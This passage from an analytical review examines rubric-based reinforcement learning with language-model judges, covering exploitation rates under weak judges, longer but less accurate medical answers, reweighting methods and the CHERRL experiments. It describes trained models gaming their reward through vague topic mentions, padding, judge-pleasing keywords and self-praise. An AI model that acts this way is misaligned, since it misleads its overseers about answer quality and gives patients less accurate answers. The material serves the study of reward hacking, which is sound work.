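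The result shows that training can improve a criterion that a preference score might hide. Separating the rewards may not have been enough on its own, because the method also added an auditor that learns and changed the rewards over time. Programs are also unusually easy to check, since a computer can run them. A separate reward for accuracy on the insulin question would still depend on a judge who can find the false sentence.

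## Does rubric training leave some criteria behind?

Rubric training produces a verdict on every criterion, so researchers can track which ones improve. Mahmoud and colleagues did this in the most detail. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward in one run and GPT-OSS-120B in another, with all other settings the same. GPT-4o-mini was the weaker judge. On science answers, it agreed with the majority of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 75.8% of verdicts, compared with 92.1% for GPT-OSS-120B.

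### Credit that the panel rejects

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end of each run or close to it, but the panel's score did not. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 (out of 1) by step 250, then levelled off and ended at 0.36.

To measure how much of the new credit was false, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they collected answers to the same 300 test prompts and looked for criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

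$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}\, U_{ik}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{ik}\, N_{ik}}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ on prompt $i$. $N_{ik}$ is 1 if the training judge newly credits the criterion, and $U_{ik}$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. A credit that only some panel members reject does not count as false, so the measure is conservative.

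| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies had the same problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel scored the answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

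The rate can rise even if the policy doesn't fool the judge more often. Suppose that 39 of every 100 new credits are false at first. If false credits stay at 39 while genuine ones fall from 61 to 21, the rate reaches 65%. Some of the increase may therefore come from the policy running out of real improvements, but this would not explain why the panel's score eventually fell.

HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result. GPT-4.1 marked answers to 1,000 of its prompts, and the starting model scored 0.214. Under the weak judge, the policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its improvement. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and scored 0.316 at step 450. Since only the judge differed, this is good evidence that a judge's accuracy affects how much a policy really improves. The result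 doesn't show which criteria training neglects, because both the exploitation rate and the HealthBench score combine all of them.

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a way to detect stalled progress without a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, collected the answers it wrote, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

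The same test gives some evidence about whether the policy could have done better. With the rubric in its prompt, even the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine, about twice the best score that a model trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric. But many criteria state the exact fact an answer should contain, so the model could copy it. The result shows that the model could write answers that satisfy the rubric, but it doesn't show that the model knew the medicine.

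### Three ways to earn credit too easily

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits. GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then described in one sentence why each credit was wrong. A smaller model sorted the descriptions into three main types. The insulin examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Failure | Share | Example from the study | How it could look in an insulin answer |
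|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for three items, each explained, and the judge accepts several examples without the explanations | The answer should say how to recognise and treat low blood sugar, but only says how to recognise it |
| Unstated content treated as stated | 34.6% | The judge credits a recommendation that lacks the required reason | The answer should explain why to change injection sites, but only says to change them |
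| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The judge checks that the topic is right, not that the specific claim is there | The answer should say to refrigerate unopened pens, but only says to store insulin carefully |

These failures suggest that a criterion's score can rise during training even if the policy doesn't learn part of what the criterion requires. If a criterion requires telling the patient to change injection sites and explaining why, but the judge gives full credit for the instruction alone, the policy gets no extra reward for the explanation. A table of scores by criterion would show an improvement but not that the explanation was missing.

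The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in rubric checking, rather than blind spots in one model. They may be right, but their method made similar proportions more likely. They told GPT-5.4 to describe each failure without mentioning its subject matter, which would hide differences between medicine and science. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, so it had helped identify the errors it was explaining.

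A judge can also reward an explanation for its vocabulary. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-checking system in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. A judge compared the second model's explanations with those of human reviewers. This judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, and the rewritten instructions came to require a stock passage full of them at the start of every explanation. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at finding faulty clauses did not change.

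The optimiser found those keywords without being pointed towards them, because using them was an easier way to raise the score than finding faults more accurately. However, Wahi also reports that the judge had failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase, so some of the new passes may have been deserved, and the rise may overstate the deception. The optimiser rewrote prompts instead of training weights, and each compliance test set had fewer than 20 cases.

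### A higher rubric score and a worse answer

A stronger judge makes fewer of these errors, but that may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the starting model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when it judged without them.

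The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column of the table gives the change for the same policy on HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
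| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. In medicine, it fell by about 2.3 points under the weak judge and about 1 point under the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 points under the weak judge and about 0.3 under the strong one. Better detection therefore prevented more than half of the loss in both fields, but even the best of the four policies won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

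Even without the rubrics, the judges had instructions in their prompt to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained policy's answers were nearly three times as long as the starting model's (5,778 characters against 2,086), so these instructions probably increased the preference for the starting model. The judges also rated every quality in one pass, so a poor impression of a bloated answer may have lowered its rating for factual correctness.

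Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also extracted individual claims from the answers and checked them. Both the total number of claims and the number of incorrect ones rose during training. For a given prompt, answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect ones (0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect ones (−0.01). A patient may therefore read more false statements about insulin even if each statement is no less reliable than before. That counts as lower accuracy if the criterion concerns the whole answer, but not if it concerns the average claim.

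### What the rubrics asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to the rubrics' focus, which is mostly on what to include. A rubric's author can list facts, disclaimers and headings, but cannot list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. As a result, presence-based criteria held about nine tenths of the weight. The 14.9-percentage-point rise on those criteria and the 2.0-point fall on absence-based ones, described earlier, came from the medical run with the strong judge.

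Once weighted, the changes on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the rubric score, while those on absence-based criteria took away less than 0.2. A developer watching the total would hardly have noticed the loss. Longer answers satisfied more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53 within prompts), but length had no relationship with absence-based ones.

The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, whose criteria are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. Satisfaction rose by 8.7 points on presence-based criteria and fell by 0.3 on absence-based ones. The reversal was also weaker. Among the 718 prompts with a clear winner under both methods, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 68%, while judges without it preferred the starting model on 57%.

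Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. That balance cannot explain why the ratings fell less, because the judges who gave them never saw the criteria, and the policy had trained on the same rubrics as before. A more likely reason is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew to only 1.7 times their original length.

Scores on absence-based criteria did not improve on either set of prompts, but the evidence that training made them worse is weak. A fall of 2.0 points in one run could be chance, and scores for the different kinds of criteria in that group did not all move in the same direction. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the variation between training runs. Their reference is itself a panel of models. Their evidence on the cause is correlational, because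 they did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance of criteria.

### Does the reversal happen in other runs?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the medical result with three training runs per method and policies from Qwen3, the next generation of the same model family. It measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria, and appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training Qwen3-4B raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a further set of runs, appropriateness fell by 20 points within the first 50 steps, so stopping a little early would not have avoided the loss.

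The study also tested the reward by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it, so the recommendation had almost no effective weight. It is unclear from this test whether the judge missed the deletion or the rubric gave the recommendation too few points.

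Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two models that compared answers without a rubric disagreed on science, where one preferred the untrained policy in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. Both preferred it in medicine, in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs, so the preference for the untrained policy is much better established in medicine than in science.

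*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss in appropriateness to adding up the criteria, and disputes that the rubrics left out important faults. As evidence, it reports that appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.9 when the same criteria were grouped and an answer had to meet every criterion in a group to earn credit. That recovers only about a third of the loss, so missing criteria and judge error may also contribute. After training, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the policy's answer while the evaluation judge failed it on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training.

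### Better judges do not always train better policies

If poor detection caused most of the trouble, the most accurate judge should usually produce the best policy. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used five judges to train policies on medical and science rubrics, and found that the choice of judge alone substantially changed the policies' quality.

However, accuracy explains only part of such differences. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) screened 52 possible judges and selected 12 for training experiments on medical, legal and financial prompts. They used F1 to measure each judge's agreement with three frontier models. F1 combines the share of the judge's credit that is deserved with the share of deserved credit that the judge gives. The frontier models also scored the trained policies.

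A judge with higher agreement did not always train a better policy. On the hard HealthBench prompts, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 of 0.76 and Gemma 4 31B had 0.83, but policies trained with either scored 0.34. Qwen3 8B also had an F1 of about 0.76, yet training with it made the policy worse. LFM2 24B, a much weaker judge with an F1 of 0.54, still improved an 8-billion-parameter policy on the same prompts, but a 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained with it fell well below its starting score.

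Plesner and colleagues do not identify the reason, but it may be that F1 treats all errors alike. Two judges with the same F1 can make mistakes on different criteria, and training will do more harm with the judge whose mistakes are easier for the policy to exploit. Plesner and colleagues measured agreement on a fixed set of answers, so they could not see whether a judge became less accurate as the policy changed. The overall scores also do not show whether the poorly detected criteria were the ones that lagged.

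### Runs that report separate criteria

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report what looks like direct support for the claim. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge and about seven criteria per prompt. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about content and facts remained unresolved.

This is weak evidence, though. The researchers sorted the criteria using keywords and examined only four groups of answers at each checkpoint. The average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best checkpoint, which they chose using those same prompts. When another judge scored new answers, the improvement was 0.023, small enough to be due to chance. Later in training, the score fell to 0.629.

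Rao and Callison-Burch also tested the judge on 100 artificial conversations. It accepted 70 of 72 factually accurate answers and 11 of 28 inaccurate ones, which gives a reward gain of 0.58 for accuracy. It recognised only 2 of 14 answers that were too long, yet at the best checkpoint the average answer was a third shorter than before training. This fits the earlier point that poor detection alone does not make a fault more common.

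In another experiment, Rao and Callison-Burch used rubric feedback to revise the model's instructions for reviewing scientific papers, without changing its weights. A single revision raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85. But the share of concise reviews fell from 100% to 50%, and 40% to 60% of the reviews still contained invented details. They attribute both problems to the longer, more structured format that the new instructions required.

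*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, found almost the opposite. It trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated medical consultations. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each consultation on 26 criteria in six areas, with further penalties for serious mistakes such as inventing clinical information. The judge had the correct diagnosis and scored each area in a separate call. Nearly every reported criterion improved, but at different speeds. Documentation reached its ceiling immediately, questions about the patient's history improved fastest over the first 75 steps, and communication was still rising slowly at the end.

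The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 200 standard consultations not used to train the policy. Because higher starting scores leave less room to improve, the last column divides each improvement by the difference between the starting score and 5.

| Criterion | Before | After | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on when to seek further help | 4.56 | 4.92 | 82% |
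| Overall management of the illness | 3.98 | 4.52 | 53% |
| Questions about symptoms | 3.85 | 4.34 | 43% |
| Questions about exposures | 2.27 | 3.39 | 41% |
| Questions about social life and habits | 1.31 | 2.64 | 36% |
| Building a relationship with the patient | 2.85 | 3.27 | 20% |
| Responding to emotions | 2.63 | 3.06 | 18% |

Questions about social life and habits gained the most raw points, mainly because they started so low. Relative to how much each criterion could still improve, the two communication criteria lagged. Weight does not explain why they fell behind the questions about the patient's history, because communication and history-taking each carried a ninth of the main reward. A judge can check whether the doctor asked about exposures more easily than it can decide whether a reply was kind enough, so the result fits the weakest version of the claim. It does not test the claim,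 because the researchers did not measure how well the judge detected each criterion. Responding to emotions may also be harder to learn.

The safety results also improved more where the policy had to do something than where it had to avoid something. In 200 consultations with difficult or deceptive patients, the policy missed a critical question in 43.5%, down from 65.5%, and a warning sign in 31.5%, down from 45.5%. A policy can correct the first fault, and often the second, by asking more questions. Harmful recommendations, which it must avoid making, fell from 21.5% to 16.5%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Underestimates of urgency had little room to improve, since they began at eight consultations (4.0%) and ended at nine (4.5%).

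The training judge also produced these scores, so they could hide neglect of some criteria. As an independent check, board-certified clinicians compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred the trained policy in 87.6% of cases overall, in 90.7% for how completely it gathered information, and in 75.3% for its management plan. Unlike the policies of Mahmoud and colleagues, this one raised its rubric score without losing the approval of outside judges. Liévin and colleagues started with a much stronger model, gave the judge the correct diagnosis, and penalised both invented information and overlong conversations. They did not vary these features separately, so we cannot tell which of them mattered.

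## Is the judge's perception the cause?

Criteria improve at different speeds, and a better judge usually trains a better policy. Neither fact shows that the slow criteria are slow because the judge detects them poorly. They might instead have low weight, have little room to improve, be hard for the policy to learn, or be missing from the rubric. Separating these explanations requires comparing criteria that differ in only one of these respects, or running an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

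### Seven kinds of criteria in one run

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort the 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts by what the judge has to check. The table shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training with the strong judge. The last column is the improvement divided by the gap between the starting rate and 100%.

| Kind of criterion | Typical demand | Weight | Before | After | Change (points) | Share of possible improvement |
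|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic mention | Discuss treatment options | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +23.4 | 36% |
| List of items | Name at least three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +18.1 | 25% |
| Specific assertion | State a particular medical fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +12.5 | 16% |
| Safety disclaimer | Advise seeing a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 | 47% |
| Style and communication | Use clear language without jargon | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +5.7 | 12% |
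| Verified correctness | Contain no false medical statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 | 5% |
| Constraint | Do not invent eligibility rules | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 | None |

Mahmoud and colleagues use these figures to contrast presence-based with absence-based criteria, but they don't discuss a nearly matched pair among them. Topic mentions and verified correctness had almost the same share of the weight and starting rate, yet topic mentions rose by 23.4 points and correctness by 2.9. Weight and headroom can't explain much of that gap, and omission can't explain it because both kinds of criterion were in the rubrics. If the number of criteria roughly follows the weight, there are more than 400 of each kind, so the choice of test prompts is also an unlikely explanation.

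Detectability could explain this result, but so could difficulty. A judge can see at a glance whether an answer discusses treatment options, but it has to check every sentence to confirm that nothing is false. The first criterion is also easier for the policy to meet, because mentioning a topic takes one phrase, while a correct answer has to be right throughout. These answers nearly tripled in length during training, which gave the policy more to get right.

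The weights are also less well matched than they seem. An answer that states a specific fact about a treatment also mentions the treatment, so the reward for specific assertions, which had half the weight, probably increased topic mentions too, while correctness had no similar benefit. Among answers to the same prompt, length correlated with topic mentions at 0.30 and with verified correctness at 0.07.

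On HealthBench, the gap disappears when each gain is measured against the room for improvement. The same policy went from 40.1% to 48.7% on topic mentions and from 68.5% to 73.2% on verified correctness, which is 14% and 15% of the possible improvement. Many HealthBench criteria are worded as faults to avoid, so its correctness criteria may be a different kind of test. Still, a gap that appears on one set of prompts but not on another is weak evidence for a general claim.

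The rest of the table counts against weight as the main cause. Safety disclaimers rose almost three times as much as specific assertions, even though they had about a sixth of the weight. Across the seven kinds, the rank correlation between weight and improvement is 0.07. The correlation between headroom and improvement is 0.71, although seven data points are too few to establish much.

Detectability alone does not easily explain the slow progress on specific assertions. The criterion gives the fact, so the judge mostly has to look for it. The policy never sees the rubric and needs a different fact for each prompt, whereas one sentence about seeing a doctor will satisfy the disclaimer criterion on almost every prompt. This difference in difficulty explains the slow progress well. The judge may still have contributed by crediting vague statements in place of precise ones. *MetaRubric* (2026)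 points out that repeated credit of this kind can lead GRPO to reinforce generic statements.

The result for style is also a problem for the claim. If training improved the most visible qualities first, style should have been near the top of the table, but it improved by only 12% of the possible amount. Perhaps the longer answers became harder to read. "Clear language" may also be less visible than it sounds, since model judges often disagree about readability.

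Constraints were the only kind of criterion that answers satisfied less often after training, and the rate fell on HealthBench too, from 73.9% to 69.4%. The judge's poor detection of constraints would not cause a decline by itself, so competition with added content may have contributed. Answers that made more claims tended to satisfy fewer constraints, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

### Headroom, as measured by the judge

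Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, attribute uneven progress to fixed weights. They argue that the reward keeps giving credit for criteria the policy already satisfies and puts too little emphasis on those with room to improve. They tested a remedy on three Qwen models, with 10,000 general and 10,000 science prompts.

For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and another Qwen model judged them in pairs. The judge scored both answers on every criterion, from 0 to 10 for matters of degree and either 0 or 10 for strict rules. The answer with the higher weighted total won, and each answer's reward depended on its wins and losses against the other seven.

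Huang and colleagues grouped the criteria by the untrained model's scores, calling those below 5 hard, those above 8.5 easy and the rest medium. After training with fixed weights, scores on the hard criteria rose most. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, the average rose from 3.24 to 5.24 on hard criteria, from 7.65 to 7.92 on medium ones and from 9.37 to 9.51 on easy ones. Even so, only 39.2% of answers reached the passing score on the hard criteria, compared with 88.6% on the easy ones.

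Some of the rise in scores on hard criteria may be an artefact of how the researchers chose them, since criteria picked for their low scores tend to score higher when measured again. The rise is still evidence against the idea that fixed weights make training ignore hard criteria.

Focal Reward changes the weights for every group of answers. It first estimates each criterion's saturation, $P_k$, which is the group's average score on the criterion as a fraction of the maximum. Answers with a higher reward count for more in this average, so that it reflects what the best answers still lack. The new weight is

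$$\tilde{w}_k = (1 - P_k + \epsilon)^{\gamma} \, w_k$$

where $w_k$ is the original weight, $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and $\gamma$, set to 2, controls how strongly headroom matters. A final step rescales the weights so that their sum stays the same.

One prompt asked the model to pretend to be a man called Tong Chi Ming who lives in the UK. The criterion requiring a first-person answer had a saturation of 0.55, while the other five were between 0.80 and 0.92. Focal Reward raised that criterion's share of the weight from 37.5% to 78.2%. After training with fixed weights, the model's best answer was a detailed third-person profile, which scored 2 on that criterion. After training with Focal Reward, the model introduced itself as Tong Chi Ming in an answer that scored 10 and was a third shorter.

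The table shows the average score on hard criteria and the share of answers that passed them.

| Prompts | Model | Score before | Score, fixed weights | Score, Focal Reward | Passed, fixed weights | Passed, Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.24 | 5.24 | 5.71 | 39.2% | 47.4% |
| General | Qwen3-8B | 2.87 | 4.82 | 5.18 | 35.9% | 42.6% |
| General | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.74 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 29.4% | 34.5% |
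| Science | Qwen2.5-7B | 3.68 | 6.22 | 6.63 | 39.0% | 49.4% |
| Science | Qwen3-8B | 2.58 | 4.92 | 5.34 | 41.6% | 49.2% |
| Science | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.47 | 4.85 | 5.18 | 38.4% | 47.5% |

Scores on easy criteria hardly changed, and the answers were about 17% to 32% shorter than with fixed weights. Across six outside benchmarks, the better of two versions of Focal Reward beat the best fixed-weight method by an average of 2.19 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.38 for Qwen3-8B and 2.50 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The improvement was about one point on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test whose scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

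The method worked only if the weights kept changing. When Huang and colleagues froze them at their first values, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 46.0 on the four general benchmarks, about the same as with equal fixed weights (46.1) and below the full method (48.6).

Reweighting helped with the same judge and rubric, so the judge could see the hard criteria at least partly, and the policy was able to improve on them. The experiment doesn't show whether too small a weight or too small a gain had held those criteria back, because a larger weight speeds up progress in either case.

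Reweighting can also override the rubric's priorities. Another prompt came from someone trying to write a story about an ancient curse. Reweighting raised the criterion for suggestions on how to develop the story further from 11.1% of the weight to 72.5%. The new answer did include such suggestions, but given their original weight, they were presumably not meant to count for more than the story.

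A more serious limitation is that a judge of the kind used in training also did the scoring. If the judge can't detect a fault, it gives high scores, and the criterion ends up among the easy ones. The hard criteria are therefore those where the judge detected the policy's failures. This analysis can't reveal the faults that a judge misses, which are the ones the claim is about. Huang and colleagues accept that a judge's errors can carry over into the saturation estimates and the weights.

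The reweighting could make neglect worse if the judge is lenient. The judge in the earlier example passes 98% of accurate insulin answers and 90% of inaccurate ones. If half the answers are accurate, it passes 94% of all answers on accuracy, so accuracy looks almost solved even though half the answers contain errors. If the judge passes half the answers on format, the formula, starting from equal weights and using a plain average for saturation, would cut accuracy's share of the weight from 50% to about 1%.

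The same caution applies to the inactive criteria in *RuACT*, which are those where every answer in a group got the same verdict. *RuACT* reports that 75% of prompts had at least one criterion that all answers met and another that none met, and notes that reweighting cannot create a difference between answers that got the same verdict. The natural explanation is that these criteria were too easy or too hard, but some may have looked fully met only because the judge passed every answer.

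### How much difficulty predicts

Yazdani and colleagues offer a more direct comparison between a criterion's difficulty and how well its verdicts distinguish answers. Their model gives each answer $i$ an overall quality $z_i$. The probability that it passes criterion $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = F\big(a_j (z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty $b_j$ is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing. The discrimination $a_j$ sets how sharply the chance rises with quality.

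The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the answer's other verdicts. They scored each method by how often it gave a real pass a higher probability than a real fail, so guessing would score 50%. Averaging the other verdicts scored 69.3%. A model in which only difficulty varied between criteria scored 79.4%, and letting discrimination vary as well raised this to 79.5%.

Criteria seem to differ much more in how often answers pass them than in how sharply passing tracks quality. This is only indirect evidence against detectability, because the model estimates everything, including quality, from the judge's own verdicts. If the judge is too strict on a criterion, that strictness appears in the model as difficulty. The fitting procedure can also pull the discrimination values towards 1, which would make them look more alike than they are.

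Yazdani and colleagues then used the estimated quality as the reward instead of the weighted sum. This raised scores on the hardest medical and science criteria by 2.8 to 5.6 points over ordinary GRPO with the same judge, GPT-5.5. As with Focal Reward, lagging criteria could improve without a more perceptive judge. Each result comes from one training run.

### Planting something for the judge to reward

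An experiment can settle more than these comparisons, because the researcher decides what the judge sees. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL for this purpose. It adds a known bias to an ordinary rubric judge:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

The clean score $J_{\text{clean}}$ comes from a model that applies the rubric. A second judge checks only for one worthless habit and sets $b$ to 1 if it finds the habit and 0 otherwise. The bonus $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main runs. The habits were certain favoured words, a rigid output format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. A self-praising answer about insulin might end with the claim that it has fully addressed the patient's concerns.

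Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, with one habit per run. They counted reward hacking as starting once the bonus had clearly separated the biased reward from the clean one and the habit had become common among high-scoring answers. The odds ratio in the table covers the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means that successful answers showed the habit more often than unsuccessful ones.

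| Training data | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |

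The benchmark for the instruction runs was IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The untrained model scored 31.7 on it, and training with the clean judge raised this to 33.3. On HealthBench, training with the clean judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. All six models in the table scored lower than the model trained with the clean judge, and four scored lower than the untrained model.

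This is the best causal evidence that rewarding something highly visible can reduce real quality, because only the bonus changed. The clean judge is also a model, but two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

CHERRL also shows that a policy does not always learn a feature the judge can see. In two further runs, the judge rewarded blessing phrases in instruction-following answers and a rigid format in medical ones, and the policy learned neither. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them. That fits how GRPO works, since a bonus has no effect until at least one answer in a group earns it.

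Some habits spread slowly even after the model discovers them. When the researchers asked the untrained model to produce each habit, it succeeded in only 66% of attempts for the rigid format, compared with 95% to 100% for the other three. During training, the format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. The size of the bonus may have made little difference partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which a larger bonus increases. For favoured words on HealthBench, however, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start at step 70 instead of step 133.

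The odds ratios suggest that it also matters whether a habit already went with success. Habits that did tended to take hold early, probably because training reinforced them along with good answers. This pattern comes from only six runs on two datasets, but it agrees with the covariance formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, in which a property rises faster if high-reward answers already have it.

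CHERRL tests only half of the claim. It adds a worthless criterion that the judge sees very well, and does not change how well the judge sees the real criteria. It therefore shows what a visible distraction can do, but not what happens when the judge sees a valuable criterion badly. In the terms used earlier, it varies an effective weight by giving points to a criterion that should earn none.

### Changing what the judge sees on one criterion

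The runs by Mahmoud and colleagues vary how well the judge sees real criteria. Swapping only the judge changed how much the policy improved, so the judge was a cause. But the strong judge was better overall, and the researchers break the results down by seven kinds of criterion only for the policy trained with that judge. Without the same breakdown for the policy trained with the weak judge, we can't tell whether the strong judge helped most on the criteria where its advantage in perception was largest.

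In their ratings without a rubric, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety became worse than in the starting model in all four runs, and more so with the weak judge. Length may explain part of this. In medicine, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak judge and 2.8 times under the strong one, and in science to 2.4 and 1.6 times. A judge that gives credit too easily may lead a policy to add material, which would make answers less concise and introduce false statements even if the judge could assess accuracy as well as the other qualities.

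Fan and colleagues show how unequal gains on individual criteria affect the reward, using fixed answers and no training. They compared pairs in which one answer truly satisfied more criteria than the other. The reward ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unequal gains widened the better answer's lead, and 86.4% when they narrowed it. Poor detection of particular criteria can therefore give the worse answer the higher reward, which is the first step in the proposed mechanism.

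Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards show how errors in the reward affect learning, but they usually use only one criterion. In the coding runs by Rad and colleagues, lower values of Youden's index produced smaller improvements. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) derives a similar result for yes-or-no rewards with random errors, and finds that these errors can also make training end at a worse point. Experiments with only one criterion can't show whether training favours some criteria over others.

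The coding study by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye comes closest to the missing experiment, though it wasn't designed for that purpose. They corrupted the test results but not the penalty for badly formatted code, which made one criterion harder to detect while the other stayed fully visible. Detectability had a modest effect on progress until almost no signal remained. However, the scores combine the two criteria, and most of the noise was of the milder kind that reverses whole groups of answers.

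A proper test would also corrupt the judge's verdicts on the other criterion. A researcher could start with a judge that sees both format and accuracy well, then add errors to its accuracy verdicts in some runs and to its format verdicts in others. If detectability causes the imbalance, the criterion with the errors should fall behind in each case. If accuracy lags even when only the format verdicts are wrong, difficulty is the better explanation. Further runs that halve a criterion's weight would show whether poor detection acts like a lower weight, as the mathematics of effective weights suggests. The errors should include consistent blind spots as well as random mistakes. Programming tasks would be convenient to start with, since tests can check correctness and a simple program can check format. None of the studies discussed so far has trained policies this way.

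## Does weighting criteria by judge reliability correct the imbalance?

A developer who suspects that the judge sees format better than accuracy can try to compensate by adjusting the weights. But "weight each criterion by the judge's reliability" can mean giving more weight to the criteria the judge measures well, so that the score relies more on good measurements, or the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria it measures badly in order to boost them.

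Strictly speaking, reliability only means consistency, so Youden's index, $J$, suits both purposes better.

### The worked example with new weights

In the insulin example, the judge has a $J$ of 0.90 on format and 0.20 on accuracy, and both criteria start with the same weight. If the developer makes $w_k$ proportional to $J_k$, the effective weight, $w_k J_k$, becomes proportional to $J_k^2$, and the ratio of format's effective weight to accuracy's rises from 4.5 to about 20. If the developer makes $w_k$ proportional to $1/J_k$, the effective weights are equal.

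| Format / accuracy | Equal weights | Proportional to $J$ | Inverse to $J$ |
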